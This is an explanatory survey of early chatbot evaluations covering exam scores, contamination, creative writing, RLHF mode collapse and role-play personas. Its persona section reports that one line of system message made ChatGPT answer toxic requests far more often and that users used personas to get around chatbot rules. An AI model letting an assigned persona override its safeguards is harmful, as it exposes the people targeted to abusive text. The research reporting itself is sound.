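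**Spatial reasoning.** ChatGPT got 5 of 20 questions right when they described positions by clock face, and 17 of 20 when they used words such as "under". For example, when told that G was at Y's 6 o'clock and asked where Y was in relation to G, it answered "to the right" instead of "above".

**Mathematics.** ChatGPT could handle simple word problems. In an example from Qin and colleagues, someone starts with 43 lives, loses 8 and then gains 39. ChatGPT gave the correct total of 74, while text-davinci-003 answered 120. ChatGPT did worse on harder problems, and scored 34% on a collection of competition mathematics tested by Laskar and colleagues.

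Even for simple problems, the score depended on how the researchers worded the prompt. Three of the four teams used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. ChatGPT solved 23.8% of them when Qin and colleagues asked for the answer straight away, and 78.9% when they first added the sentence "Let's think step by step." This technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, helps because the model writes out intermediate results and can then use them to predict the answer. On the same collection, Kocoń and colleagues measured 71.4% and Laskar and colleagues 87.7%. A statement about whether ChatGPT could do school mathematics should therefore specify both the prompt and the version.

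Low scores sometimes reflected a disagreement about what the question meant. One puzzle said that Brian was a yellow swan and Bernhard was a swan, then asked for Bernhard's colour. The expected answer was yellow. ChatGPT replied, defensibly, that the facts did not specify the colour. It scored 0 of 30 on puzzles of this kind, but 20 of 30 when Bang and colleagues asked explicitly for a "reasonable inference". The same change raised GPT-4's score from 0 to 25.

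### Languages with little text online

ChatGPT answered best in languages that are common on the web. Bang and colleagues asked it to translate 30 English sentences into each of several languages and had native speakers check the results. It got 25 right in French, 6 in Javanese and none in Sundanese, which has about 32 million speakers in Indonesia. It replied to one request for a Sundanese translation in Indonesian, a related language with far more text online.

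It understood these languages better than it wrote them. It judged whether Javanese sentences were positive or negative with 78% accuracy, close to its 84% in English. In Buginese, which has even less text online, accuracy fell to 56%.

ChatGPT was also worse at reasoning in languages other than English. Laskar and colleagues found that it scored 87.7% on a grade-school mathematics test in English but 57.2% on a multilingual version. *GPTEval* (2023), a survey of early assessments, lists a study in which prompting ChatGPT in English improved its results even when the task was in another language.

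### What follow-up prompts could fix

Users could ask ChatGPT to correct its answers, and Bang and colleagues measured how much this helped. ChatGPT's first summaries of conversations were usually too long. When asked "Please make the summary shorter", it wrote new ones whose word overlap with the reference summaries was 8 points higher. The researchers also had ChatGPT draw 50 national flags by writing code. Only 4% of the first drawings had no errors, compared with 24% after two rounds of correction.

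These tests did not measure whether follow-ups improved answers to questions, but one conversation suggests how they could. A user asked ChatGPT for restaurants rated 3 or higher, then for Italian food, and it recommended a pizzeria rated 2. When the user pointed out the earlier condition, it dropped the pizzeria. The user could catch the mistake because the ratings were in the conversation. In the flag test, too, the researchers told ChatGPT what was wrong each time. Someone who asks a question because they do not know the answer is less able to point out mistakes. ChatGPT also sometimes kept a wrong answer through several rounds of prompting.

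### Medical and bar exams

Professional exams drew more public attention than research datasets because readers knew what it meant for a person to pass one. In *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT sample questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, a three-part exam that doctors must pass to practise in the US. They left out questions with images and asked the rest in both multiple-choice and open-ended form.

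ChatGPT scored at or near the pass mark of roughly 60% on all three steps. These scores exclude responses in which it did not settle on one of the available answers. If those count as wrong, as a blank would in the real exam, its Step 1 score drops below 50%. The study therefore supports the claim that ChatGPT came close to passing, but not that it passed.

GPT-4's result on the bar exam, which American lawyers take to qualify, was much stronger. In *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2023) tested it on all three parts of the Uniform Bar Exam: multiple-choice questions, essays and practical writing tasks. GPT-4 answered about 76% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with an average of about 68% for human candidates. The researchers estimated its total score at 297 out of 400, enough to pass in every state that used the exam. OpenAI announced a nearly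 identical score and said this placed GPT-4 around the top 10% of test takers, while GPT-3.5 was around the bottom 10%.

Eric Martínez examined the top-10% claim in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024). The figure appeared to rest on results from February sittings in Illinois. Many February candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July, and they score well below the general population of candidates. The same GPT-4 score looks less impressive beside other groups:

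| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile overall | Percentile on the written parts |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates at a July sitting | Below 69th | About 48th |
| First-time candidates | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but found problems in how the researchers had graded the written parts, so the total of 297 is uncertain. The pass still stands, but by these estimates GPT-4 was about average among people who had qualified as lawyers, and well below average at the writing, which is closer to what lawyers do at work.

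### Chatbot and physician answers compared

In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions Posted to a Public Social Media Forum* (2023), Ayers, Poliak and colleagues took 195 patient questions from a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer members of the public. They put these questions to ChatGPT in December 2022. Three licensed health professionals then compared each physician's answer with ChatGPT's, without being told which was which.

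The evaluators preferred the chatbot's answer to the physician's in 78.6% of 585 comparisons. They rated 78.5% of the chatbot's answers good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the physicians'. They rated 45.1% of the chatbot's answers empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'.

There are serious objections to reading this as a contest between ChatGPT and doctors:

- The evaluators judged overall quality, but did not separately check whether the answers were accurate or contained invented information.
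- The physicians were volunteers replying to strangers online. They had no medical records and no earlier relationship with the patient.
- ChatGPT's answers averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52. The difference could make the source easy to guess, and a longer answer has more room for both detail and sympathy.
- The evaluators were co-authors of the study, and no patients took part.

The researchers acknowledged several of these limits and proposed that chatbots draft replies for clinicians to edit. The results fit that proposal, since a clinician could correct errors in a draft and would save time writing a considerate reply. The results are weak evidence for letting patients rely on the answers directly, because accuracy matters most in that case and the study did not measure it.

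### Had the models already seen the questions?

A model can score well on a test because its training data contained the questions, which is known as contamination. If the data also contained the answers, the model may reproduce them without being able to answer a similar question. Language models are especially prone to this because developers train them on huge amounts of web text, and many tests are on the web.

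The clearest evidence that GPT-4 had seen test questions in training came from programming. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) reported in an October talk that GPT-4 had perfect results on coding problems published before 5 September 2021 and solved none published later. OpenAI said most of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. Difficulty alone would be unlikely to cause such a sharp drop at that date. They said nobody outside OpenAI could be sure whether GPT-4 had also seen the legal and medical exam questions.

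OpenAI checked its exam results for contamination by searching the training data for passages from the exam questions. It scored each exam with and without the questions it found, and reported the lower score. It concluded that the overlap had little effect on most exams. But the search looked for exact matches of short strings of characters, so it could miss reworded questions. Outsiders could not repeat the search because OpenAI did not release the training data.

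Kung and colleagues used medical questions released in June 2022, after ChatGPT's training data ended, and searched Google to check that a sample of them had not appeared earlier. ChatGPT is therefore unlikely to have memorised the answers, although older practice questions on the same topics were certainly available.

Research datasets give mixed evidence on whether ChatGPT did better on data it had been trained on. Kocoń and colleagues estimated how likely it was that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on each of their datasets, and found smaller losses on the likelier ones. But the less likely ones included the personalised emotion tasks, which were hard for other reasons. They also asked ChatGPT which datasets it had trained on, though a model has no reliable access to that information. ChatGPT could not have seen one of their datasets, a collection of Polish opinions, because they had not yet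 published it. ChatGPT's loss on that dataset was 22%, smaller than on the public Reddit comments. Contamination probably raised some scores, but it cannot explain ChatGPT's performance in general.

Laskar and colleagues found signs of a subtler kind of memorisation. They gave ChatGPT problems that changed the meaning of a familiar symbol, for instance by using the division sign in place of a digit. On one set of these, the December 2022 version got 1% right when it answered immediately and 100% when it reasoned step by step. The researchers attributed the failures to the model's memorisation of the usual notation.

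### What an exam measures in a model

A model may pass an exam without having the skill the exam is meant to certify, even if it has never seen the questions. Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A bar exam covers only part of what a lawyer does, but it works as a sample because people who can answer its questions usually have related abilities, such as noticing what a client has left out. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that this link does not hold for language models, and that such exams "tell us almost nothing" about how the models would perform in real situations.

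The early tests support this reasoning. A person who knows that K is above D when D is under K can normally also work out a position given as 6 o'clock. ChatGPT correctly answered 85% of the questions that used words like "above" and "under", but only 25% of those that used clock positions. An exam with only the first kind of question would have overstated its spatial reasoning. Examiners don't need to test people for such gaps, because few people have them.

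Bar exam scores were a useful guide to whether GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 was better at many other written problems. GPT-4 scored higher on the exam, and it also did better on family relationships, mathematics and the positions of objects in Bang and colleagues' tests. But Kocoń and colleagues found that GPT-4 did slightly worse than ChatGPT at recognising emotions. Finding out whether a model could do a lawyer's or doctor's job required tests on the work itself.

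Models in late 2026 answer far harder exam questions than early chatbots did. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2, using tools, scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test on which the best model scored 8% in early 2025. But chatbots still get some everyday facts wrong. In a test of seven chatbots that NPR described in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026), 14% of the answers given in October about how to vote were wrong or outdated.

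## How good was their creative writing?

Early users of ChatGPT shared its stories, raps and jokes, and OpenAI's customers asked InstructGPT for generated text more often than for anything else. Creative writing is harder to test than question answering because a story has no answer key, so people have to judge it. Two research teams ran such tests in 2023. Professional writers did far better than the chatbots in one study, but GPT-4 got higher marks than the human writers in the other.

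### Two tests of short stories

*Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) compared chatbots with professional writers. The researchers took 12 short stories published in *The New Yorker* between 2020 and 2023, by writers including Haruki Murakami and the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux. GPT-4 reduced each plot to one sentence, from which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote a new story. The models tended to write less than the prompt asked for, so the researchers had them expand their drafts to within 200 words of the original's length. With the originals, this gave 48 stories, averaging about 1,400 words.

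Eight writers and writing teachers helped devise 14 yes-or-no questions about a story. Ten other experts then answered the questions without knowing who had written each story. Four taught creative writing at universities, two were literary agents and four were writers with master's degrees. Three experts judged each story. The table gives the percentage of yes answers for six of the questions and for all 14 together.

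| Question | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 | *New Yorker* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the parts form a satisfying whole? | 22.2 | 33.3 | 55.6 | 91.7 |
| Is the setting believable to the senses? | 16.7 | 41.7 | 58.3 | 94.4 |
| Does the ending feel earned? | 8.3 | 19.4 | 33.3 | 91.7 |
| Is it free of clichés? | 2.8 | 44.4 | 19.4 | 91.7 |
| Does it have meaning below the surface? | 2.8 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 88.9 |
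| Is its form original? | 2.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 | 63.9 |
| All 14 questions | 8.7 | 27.9 | 30.0 | 84.7 |

The models came closest to the professionals on setting and coherence, and did very badly on subtext and form. One expert complained that a GPT-3.5 story relied on stock phrases, such as reality hitting a character "like a tidal wave". The experts ranked the *New Yorker* story first in its group of four 89% of the time. They attributed more than 80% of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stories to an AI, but were more likely to attribute Claude's to an amateur. They often disagreed on individual questions but largely agreed on how many a story passed, so the totals are more trustworthy than the result for any one question.

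*A Confederacy of Models* (Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams, 2023) compared twelve models with five creative writing students on one assignment. Each had to write an epic account, in the style of John Kennedy Toole, of a fight between a pterodactyl and Ignatius J. Reilly, the hero of Toole's comic novel *A Confederacy of Dunces*. The researchers invented this strange scene so that models could not reuse an existing story. Each model wrote five versions, and each student wrote one. Ten other creative writing students scored the stories out of 10 on each of ten criteria, without knowing who or what had written them.

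| Writer | Total (of 100) | Originality | Dark humour | Epic genre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 80.2 | 7.6 | 6.0 | 8.1 |
| Claude 1.2 | 74.4 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Students | 70.1 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| Bing Chat | 69.5 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 63.0 | 5.4 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Bard | 48.2 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 4.7 |

The students beat every model on only one criterion, originality, though they also beat GPT-4 on humour. Nearly a third of GPT-4's ten-point lead came from the epic genre, where the students got their lowest mark.

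GPT-4's lead over the students is uncertain. With only ten ratings per writer, the difference in total scores was not statistically significant. It became significant when the researchers treated all ten marks on each rating sheet as separate measurements, but marks that one reader gives to one story are hardly independent. Bing Chat's figure is also questionable, because Microsoft's filter deleted most of the chatbot's stories before they were finished, and the researchers needed more than 100 attempts to get five.

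### Why the results differed

The results probably differ mainly because the studies compared the models with different human writers. One used professionals from a magazine that can choose among the world's best-known authors and prints only a few stories a year by each, while the other used student volunteers. Both results would be right if GPT-4 wrote better than a typical student and much worse than Murakami. Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams gave this explanation and also pointed to the difference in assignments. Their students and models all worked from the same prompt. In the other study, the professionals had chosen their own plots, while the models worked from a one-sentence summary of someone else's idea.

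Length may have mattered too. The models' stories about the pterodactyl averaged 379 words, so their plots had little room to become incoherent. The stories in the other study were more than three times as long, and the models reached that length by repeatedly expanding a draft, which may have added padding.

The scoring also differed. A passable ending might get a 5 or 6 on a ten-point scale, but it gets nothing on a yes-or-no question if the judge decides that it does not feel earned. The students' marking scheme gave points for grammar, formatting and including both characters, all of which chatbots do reliably. Only one of its ten criteria was about originality.

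The difference in judges is a less convincing explanation. The university teachers and literary agents had more experience than the students and may have been harder to impress, but the students were studying creative writing and had marked such work before.

Although their headline results differ, both studies found that GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-4 and Claude, and that people scored highest on originality. GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT that most people used, scored below both the students and the professionals. Chakrabarty and colleagues considered adding amateur writers, which would have made their study easier to compare with the other one. They decided against it partly because of the cost, and partly because recent research suggested that a third or more of online crowdworkers were using language models for their tasks.

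### Experts and other readers

A later study compared models with ordinary people instead. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024) asked 60 people and 60 models to write a story of up to five sentences that included three given words. The researchers asked for an unconventional story and named an obvious plot to avoid. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to systems released in 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Three groups of judges rated the stories' creativity, on a scale where 5 is high, and guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one.

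| Judges | People's stories | Models' stories | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two psychology graduate students with writing experience | 3.58 | 2.33 | 94% |
| 96 members of the public | 2.45 | 3.65 | 81% |
| Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 | 2.41 | 4.26 | 71% |

The experts preferred the people's stories by more than a point, and the public preferred the models' stories by about as much. The two groups seem to have valued different things. The public gave higher ratings to stories that used more distinct words, while the experts gave higher ratings to stories that differed in content from the others written with the same three words.

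The models did poorly at making their stories different from the others. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in their stories, while no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the people's stories. Given the words "petrol", "diesel" and "pump", one person wrote about meeting the actor Vin Diesel at the gym, where he helped the narrator "get my pump on". The experts' favorite model story for those words was about a rusted fuel pump in an overgrown field, with a robin nesting in the nozzle. The model's story is more polished, but the person's use of the words is less predictable.

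The study had only two expert judges. Its averages counted small models equally with the best ones, so they may understate what GPT-4 or Claude could do. The study cannot fully explain the disagreement between the 2023 studies, since trained readers preferred GPT-4 in one of them. But it suggests that a chatbot's story could impress the public without impressing an expert judging originality.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested the three chatbots as judges. The chatbots' answers to the 14 questions had almost no correlation with the experts' answers.

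### Jokes

Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, asked ChatGPT for a joke a thousand times in late January 2023. They used ten wordings and started a new conversation each time. A few replies contained several jokes, so they collected 1,008, and about 90% of these were the same 25 jokes. The paper gives 917 repeats in one place and 909 in another, and the counts in its appendix add up to 920, but all three are between 90% and 92% of the total.

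Four jokes made up half of the collection. The most common, which appeared 140 times, was about a scarecrow who won an award for being "outstanding in his field". All 25 were existing jokes that appeared on the web in the same words. People also retell jokes instead of inventing them. Each request began a new conversation, so ChatGPT had no record of what it had already told, and a user who asked for several jokes in one conversation might have got more variety.

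When ChatGPT departed from familiar jokes, the new versions often didn't work. In one existing joke, a man puts his watch in a blender to make time fly. ChatGPT also produced a version in which he blends his money for the same reason, which loses the pun. When asked for jokes about a particular subject, it produced newer material of mixed quality. A joke about a physics student who broke up with a lab partner because "there was no chemistry" more or less worked, but one about a cat that wanted to catch a snowflake had no punchline.

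ChatGPT was better at explaining jokes. It gave a sound explanation for 23 of the 25, including puns that depend on how a word sounds, such as "two-tired" for "too tired". But it did not recognise when a joke had failed. It invented a joke about a cookie that went to the gym to get "a-cookie-dized", and explained this as a pun on "categorized".

These results are for GPT-3.5, which also scored poorly on humour in the pterodactyl stories, with 3.3 out of 10. GPT-4, Bing Chat and Claude scored between 6.0 and 6.5, about the same as the students. The newer models could therefore write a funny scene on request, but that study did not test whether they would repeat themselves when simply asked for a joke.

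### Poems

Non-expert readers could not reliably tell ChatGPT's poems from those of famous poets. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, had GPT-3.5 write poems in the style of ten English-language poets, including Chaucer and Sylvia Plath. Readers correctly identified whether a poem was by a human or AI 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, readers rated the chatbot's poems higher overall. The researchers suggested that these poems were easier to understand than the human poets' work, which is consistent with the public's preference for the models' short stories.

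Readers in such a test see only a few poems, but people who generated many noticed that the poems were very similar and that the chatbots strongly favoured rhyme. According to *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on gwern.net, models trained on human preferences could fail to produce unrhymed poetry at all. A chatbot can write a good poem or joke even if it gives almost the same one to everybody, so researchers had to measure output diversity separately, by comparing many responses to the same request.

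### Essays written with a model's help

If many people use the same chatbot, their writing may also become more alike. Padmakumar and He (2023) tested this in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* with 38 writers hired online. The writers produced 300 essays, averaging about 375 words, on ten topics such as whether colleges should pay their athletes. They wrote 100 essays alone, 100 with GPT-3 and 100 with text-davinci-003, which was trained on human feedback and which the researchers called InstructGPT. When writing with a model, they had to press a key for suggestions at least five times per essay. Each press showed five possible continuations, and they could reject them all.

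The researchers measured how similar each essay was to the others on its topic, which they called its homogenization:

$$\text{hom}(d\mid t)=\frac{1}{|D_t|-1}\sum_{d'\in D_t,\;d'\neq d}\text{sim}(d,d')$$

- $d$ is the essay and $t$ is its topic.
- $D_t$ is the set of essays on that topic written in the same condition, and $|D_t|$ is their number.
- $\text{sim}(d,d')$ is the similarity of two essays, from 0 to 1.

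Each condition had ten essays per topic, so an essay's score is its average similarity to the other nine. A condition's score is the average over its 100 essays. For the main result, GPT-3.5 summarised each essay as a list of key points, and the researchers then measured how much the wording of each pair of lists overlapped.

| Measure | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogenization of key points | 0.1536 | 0.1578 | 0.1660 |
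| Homogenization of full essays | 0.1498 | 0.1523 | 0.1621 |
| Share of key points that were distinct | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Share of five-word phrases that were distinct | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

InstructGPT raised the homogenization of key points by 0.0124, or about 8%. The increase is statistically significant but small, and someone reading two of the essays would be unlikely to notice it. GPT-3 had no significant effect on this score. The difference is easier to see in the share of repeated key points, which rose from about 6% to 12%, although that share depends on how similar two points must be to count as the same.

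The effect was small partly because the models supplied only about a third of the characters in the essays they helped with. The writers' own sentences were about as varied as before, so the extra similarity came from the text that InstructGPT added. The five continuations it offered at a time were also more alike than GPT-3's (average similarity of 0.20 versus 0.11). Many recurring phrases in the InstructGPT essays, such as "selfish to pursue risky sports", repeated words from the essay question.

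The experiment could not isolate the effect of human feedback. InstructGPT here was a GPT-3.5 model, with a newer base model than the GPT-3 it was compared with. Some of the difference could have come from that base model, or from instruction tuning without any reward.

### Why training on a reward narrows the output

A model trained on demonstrations learns to imitate a range of responses. If people have written a hundred different jokes in reply to the same request, it learns to give each of them some probability. Reinforcement learning instead trains the model to get the highest average reward. The reward model scores each response separately, so it doesn't reward variety. If one joke scores slightly higher than the rest, the best strategy is to tell that joke every time, because any other joke would lower the average.

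The KL penalty works against this by making it costly for the assistant to move far from the demonstration-trained model. If training continued until it had found the best possible balance between reward and penalty, the probability of each response would be

$$p^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

As before, $p_0$ is the demonstration-trained model's probability for a response, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

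Suppose the demonstration-trained model tells ten jokes equally often, and the reward model scores one of them 0.1 higher than the rest. A labeller would choose that joke over another only about 52.5% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.02, the value OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the formula multiplies the joke's probability relative to each of the others by $e^{0.1/0.02}$, or about 148, so the assistant would tell it 94% of the time. With $\beta$ at 2, the joke's share would rise only from 10% to 10.5%, but labellers disliked the models that OpenAI trained with a penalty that strong.

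The penalty therefore preserves variety among responses that score equally well, but at the strength OpenAI chose, training can still turn a slight preference into a near certainty. Real training stops well before this theoretical optimum, and OpenAI mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text, so the effect on InstructGPT would have been weaker than in the example.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured the effect on a single base model, Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. They compared versions trained only on demonstrations with versions that had also gone through RLHF. One pair summarised Reddit posts, and the other followed general instructions. The researchers generated 16 responses to each of 500 prompts, then compared the responses by wording, meaning and how often they contradicted one another.

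RLHF substantially reduced the variety of responses to the same prompt. It also made responses to different prompts more alike, but to a lesser extent and only on some measures. In return, the RLHF models did better on kinds of input absent from their training, such as news articles for a model trained to summarise Reddit posts. This is usually a good trade for summaries, because most users want one accurate version. It is a worse trade for fiction, which the study did not test.

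### The argument over mode collapse

Users had noticed the sameness before these experiments. In 2022 a forum author writing as janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post about OpenAI's text-davinci-002. In machine learning, mode collapse means that a model keeps producing only a few of the many outputs it could. When janus asked text-davinci-002 for a random whole number between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97. The post linked this behaviour to RLHF, and many readers accepted this explanation.

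OpenAI later clarified that it had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate responses that people had rated highly, and had not used RLHF. Janus added a correction to the post, since the example no longer supported the claim about reinforcement learning. Imitating only highly rated responses can also reduce variety, because the training data leaves out the rest.

Researchers at the AI company Conjecture then repeated the test on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and described the results in *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a forum post from early 2023. The model did not show the preference for 97. Across several prompts, they found that the base model did not consistently have higher entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. They argued that this was expected because the KL penalty limits how far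 the entropy can change, but acknowledged that the limit might be too loose to matter in practice.

Several readers were not persuaded. One commenter had spent hours generating waka, a short unrhymed form of Japanese verse. Text-davinci-002 easily varied its topics and forms, but text-davinci-003 produced only greeting-card sentiment and no usable poems. The same commenter objected that measuring entropy one token at a time could miss this lack of variety, and recalled a model whose stories all ended in a wedding party. Such a model might have many possible next words at each point and still always reach the same ending.

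*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* later drew the same distinction between variety in a model's next-token predictions and in its finished texts, and found that training on demonstrations and training on a reward affected the two differently. This helps reconcile the Conjecture test with the results from Kirk and colleagues, who compared finished responses. The original example was wrong about how OpenAI had trained the model, but the controlled experiment supports the broader claim that RLHF makes responses more alike.

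Researchers were still working on the problem in late 2026. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (October 2026) is about models falling back on the same default responses and becoming harder to steer towards other perspectives. It cites a 2026 paper by GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, whose title describes reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as "designed to mode collapse".

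## How well did they play roles, and where did the role break down?

In role-play, the user talks to a character instead of reading about one. This ability came to be used mainly in companion chatbots such as Character.AI, which let people hold long conversations with famous or invented characters. The character a model speaks as is its persona. ChatGPT's polite default assistant was also a persona, and in February 2023 users of Bing Chat found that a polite persona like this could change into a very different one.

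### How to set a persona

A developer can set a persona with a system message, an instruction that the software places before the conversation and that applies throughout. A user can ask the chatbot to play someone. Either can also supply sample dialogue for the model to imitate.

*RoleLLM* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) combined these methods to imitate 100 characters from scripts. GPT-4 wrote a description of each character and a list of catchphrases for the system message. For each request, software picked the five most relevant exchanges from the script and presented them to the model as earlier turns of the same chat. In one example, the model plays Hannibal Lecter, the cannibal psychiatrist of *The Silence of the Lambs*, and has to count the fruits in a list. It correctly answers three, calls the user "my dear" and adds, "Quite the charming little selection of fruits, isn't it?"

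Role-play works because a persona changes which words are likely to come next. If a script describes a speaker as a pirate, "matey" is more likely in that speaker's lines than in a business letter. Base models learn from novels, screenplays and interviews, where people mostly keep talking in the same way throughout. Instruction tuning then lets a user start the character with a plain request.

### The assistant as a role

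Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that the default assistant is itself a role. In their account, a developer can turn a base model into a chatbot with only a hidden prompt and software that alternates the user's text with the model's. The prompt is written like the opening of a play, describes a helpful assistant, and usually includes sample dialogue. The model continues the script with what such an assistant would plausibly say. The software hides labels such as "BOT:", so the user sees only the replies.

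Shanahan and colleagues compare a language model to a performer in improvised theatre rather than an actor who has studied a part in advance. In their view, many characters could have produced the conversation so far, and the next reply could come from any of them. Each new message rules some characters out and makes others more likely.

"Role play with large language models" uses the game of 20 questions to show how a chatbot differs from a human player. A person thinks of an object and keeps it in mind while the other player guesses. A chatbot told to do the same gives answers consistent with its earlier ones without ever picking an object. Suppose it has said the object is alive, smaller than a person and able to fly. If the user gives up, the chatbot might say it was a sparrow. If the user then regenerates that reply, the chatbot might name a bee, which fits the answers just as well.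 A player who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one each time. A chatbot could commit to an object by recording it in a hidden note, but ordinary chatbots in 2023 kept no such note.

Characters can narrow in the same way as objects. Suppose a conversation so far fits a helpful assistant, $a$, 99 times better than a hostile one, $h$. The next sentence, $s$, is 20 times likelier to come from the hostile character. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

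$$\frac{P(h\mid s)}{P(a\mid s)}=\frac{P(h)}{P(a)}\times\frac{P(s\mid h)}{P(s\mid a)}=\frac{1}{99}\times 20$$

The probability of the hostile character rises from 1% to about 17%. A second, equally telling sentence raises it to about 80%. A real model need not calculate like this, and Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether models represent characters internally. But the arithmetic explains how a chatbot's character could change within a few messages. Both the user's sentences and the model's own count, because both become part of the text the model continues.

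### Did feedback training fix one character?

Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models, so their conclusions may not hold for chatbots trained with RLHF. If RLHF can make a chatbot tell the same joke almost every time, it might also give the chatbot one stable character. The guessing game cannot show whether it does, because a model with little variety in its output might name a sparrow every time without having chosen it at the start.

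*Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues, 2023) tests the objection better, since OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on human feedback. In March 2023 the researchers used system messages to give ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) 90 personas, and collected over half a million responses. For most of the analysis, they asked it to say something bad about a subject such as a country, religion or profession. They also had it finish sentences from an existing dataset. Software rated the toxicity of each response from 0 to 1.

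| Persona | Toxicity about a subject | Requests answered rather than declined | Toxicity when finishing a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% | 0.09 |
| A good person | 0.06 | 17% | 0.09 |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 38% | 0.11 |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 96% | 0.42 |
| Businesspeople | 0.15 | 52% | 0.11 |
| Sportspeople | 0.24 | 55% | 0.15 |
| Journalists | 0.29 | 70% | 0.15 |
| Dictators | 0.40 | 86% | 0.16 |

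The third column covers only requests meant to draw out toxic text. With no persona, ChatGPT declined most of these, so the training had made its default character fairly stable. One line in the system message could change that. A model told to speak as a bad person will unsurprisingly write offensive text, and a novelist might want exactly that. The result for "a normal person" is more troubling because nothing in that persona implies abuse, yet ChatGPT answered toxic requests about three times as often as it did by default.

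The toxicity scores overstate what an ordinary user would have seen. In most cases the researchers asked for something bad, and for each request about a subject they generated five responses and counted only the most toxic. When the model only had to finish sentences, the dictators' score was 0.16, not far above the default of 0.09. The scores also reflect the model's caricatures of people, not how those people spoke. ChatGPT was about three times as toxic when playing the boxer Muhammad Ali as it was by default, which puts his reputation at risk.

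The objection is partly right. Feedback training made a chatbot much more likely to play the assistant than other characters, but users could still get the others by asking. Some users used these personas to get around a chatbot's rules.

### Did an expert persona give better answers?

Users often told chatbots to act as an expert, hoping for better answers. Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues tested this in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (2023) with Vicuna-13B, an open model trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. They gave it multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and asked which answer it would choose if it were a certain kind of expert.

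Vicuna did best on average when playing an expert in the subject of the question, less well as an expert in a related subject, and worse still as an expert in an unrelated field. But a persona cannot supply knowledge or calculating ability that the model lacks. On high-school macroeconomics, Vicuna did little better than guessing even when playing the right expert.

The researchers also asked ChatGPT to play various people and describe kinds of birds and cars in 45 words. To measure how informative the descriptions were, they removed the names and tested how accurately a program that matches pictures with words could identify photographs from the text. The program was about twice as accurate when ChatGPT had played the right expert, an ornithologist for birds or a mechanic for cars, as when it had played the wrong one.

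This comparison doesn't show that an expert persona doubles the quality of an answer, because ChatGPT may have described birds badly as a mechanic by imitating someone who knows little about them. Its descriptions as a child support that explanation. The program identified about 4% of the cars from descriptions ChatGPT wrote as a two-year-old, compared with 54.9% from those it wrote as a twenty-year-old. The same model wrote both sets, so the gap came from the role. These comparisons between personas give only indirect evidence on whether "act as an expert" works better than an ordinary request.

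Personas affected choices as well as descriptions. In a game where Vicuna repeatedly picked one of two options with unknown rewards, it earned less when playing a two- or four-year-old than when playing a teenager or adult. Its younger personas also explored the options more, a pattern psychologists have found in real children. Salewski and colleagues also found that personas can bring in social biases the user never asked for. ChatGPT tended to describe both birds and cars better when playing a white person than when playing a black person, and described cars better as a man than as a woman.

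### How convincing were the characters?

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called RoleBench from their 100 characters, with 168,093 sample responses. They scored several systems from 0 to 100 on how closely their wording matched reference responses. The results below are for English-speaking characters.

| System | Speaking style | Accuracy of the answer | Knowledge of the character |
|---|---|---|---|
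| GPT-4 with persona prompts | 57.6 | 53.2 | 32.3 |
| Character.AI | 41.9 | 45.7 | 30.3 |
| LLaMA 7B trained on RoleBench | 32.9 | 37.6 | 38.1 |
| Vicuna-13B | 21.0 | 25.5 | 29.1 |
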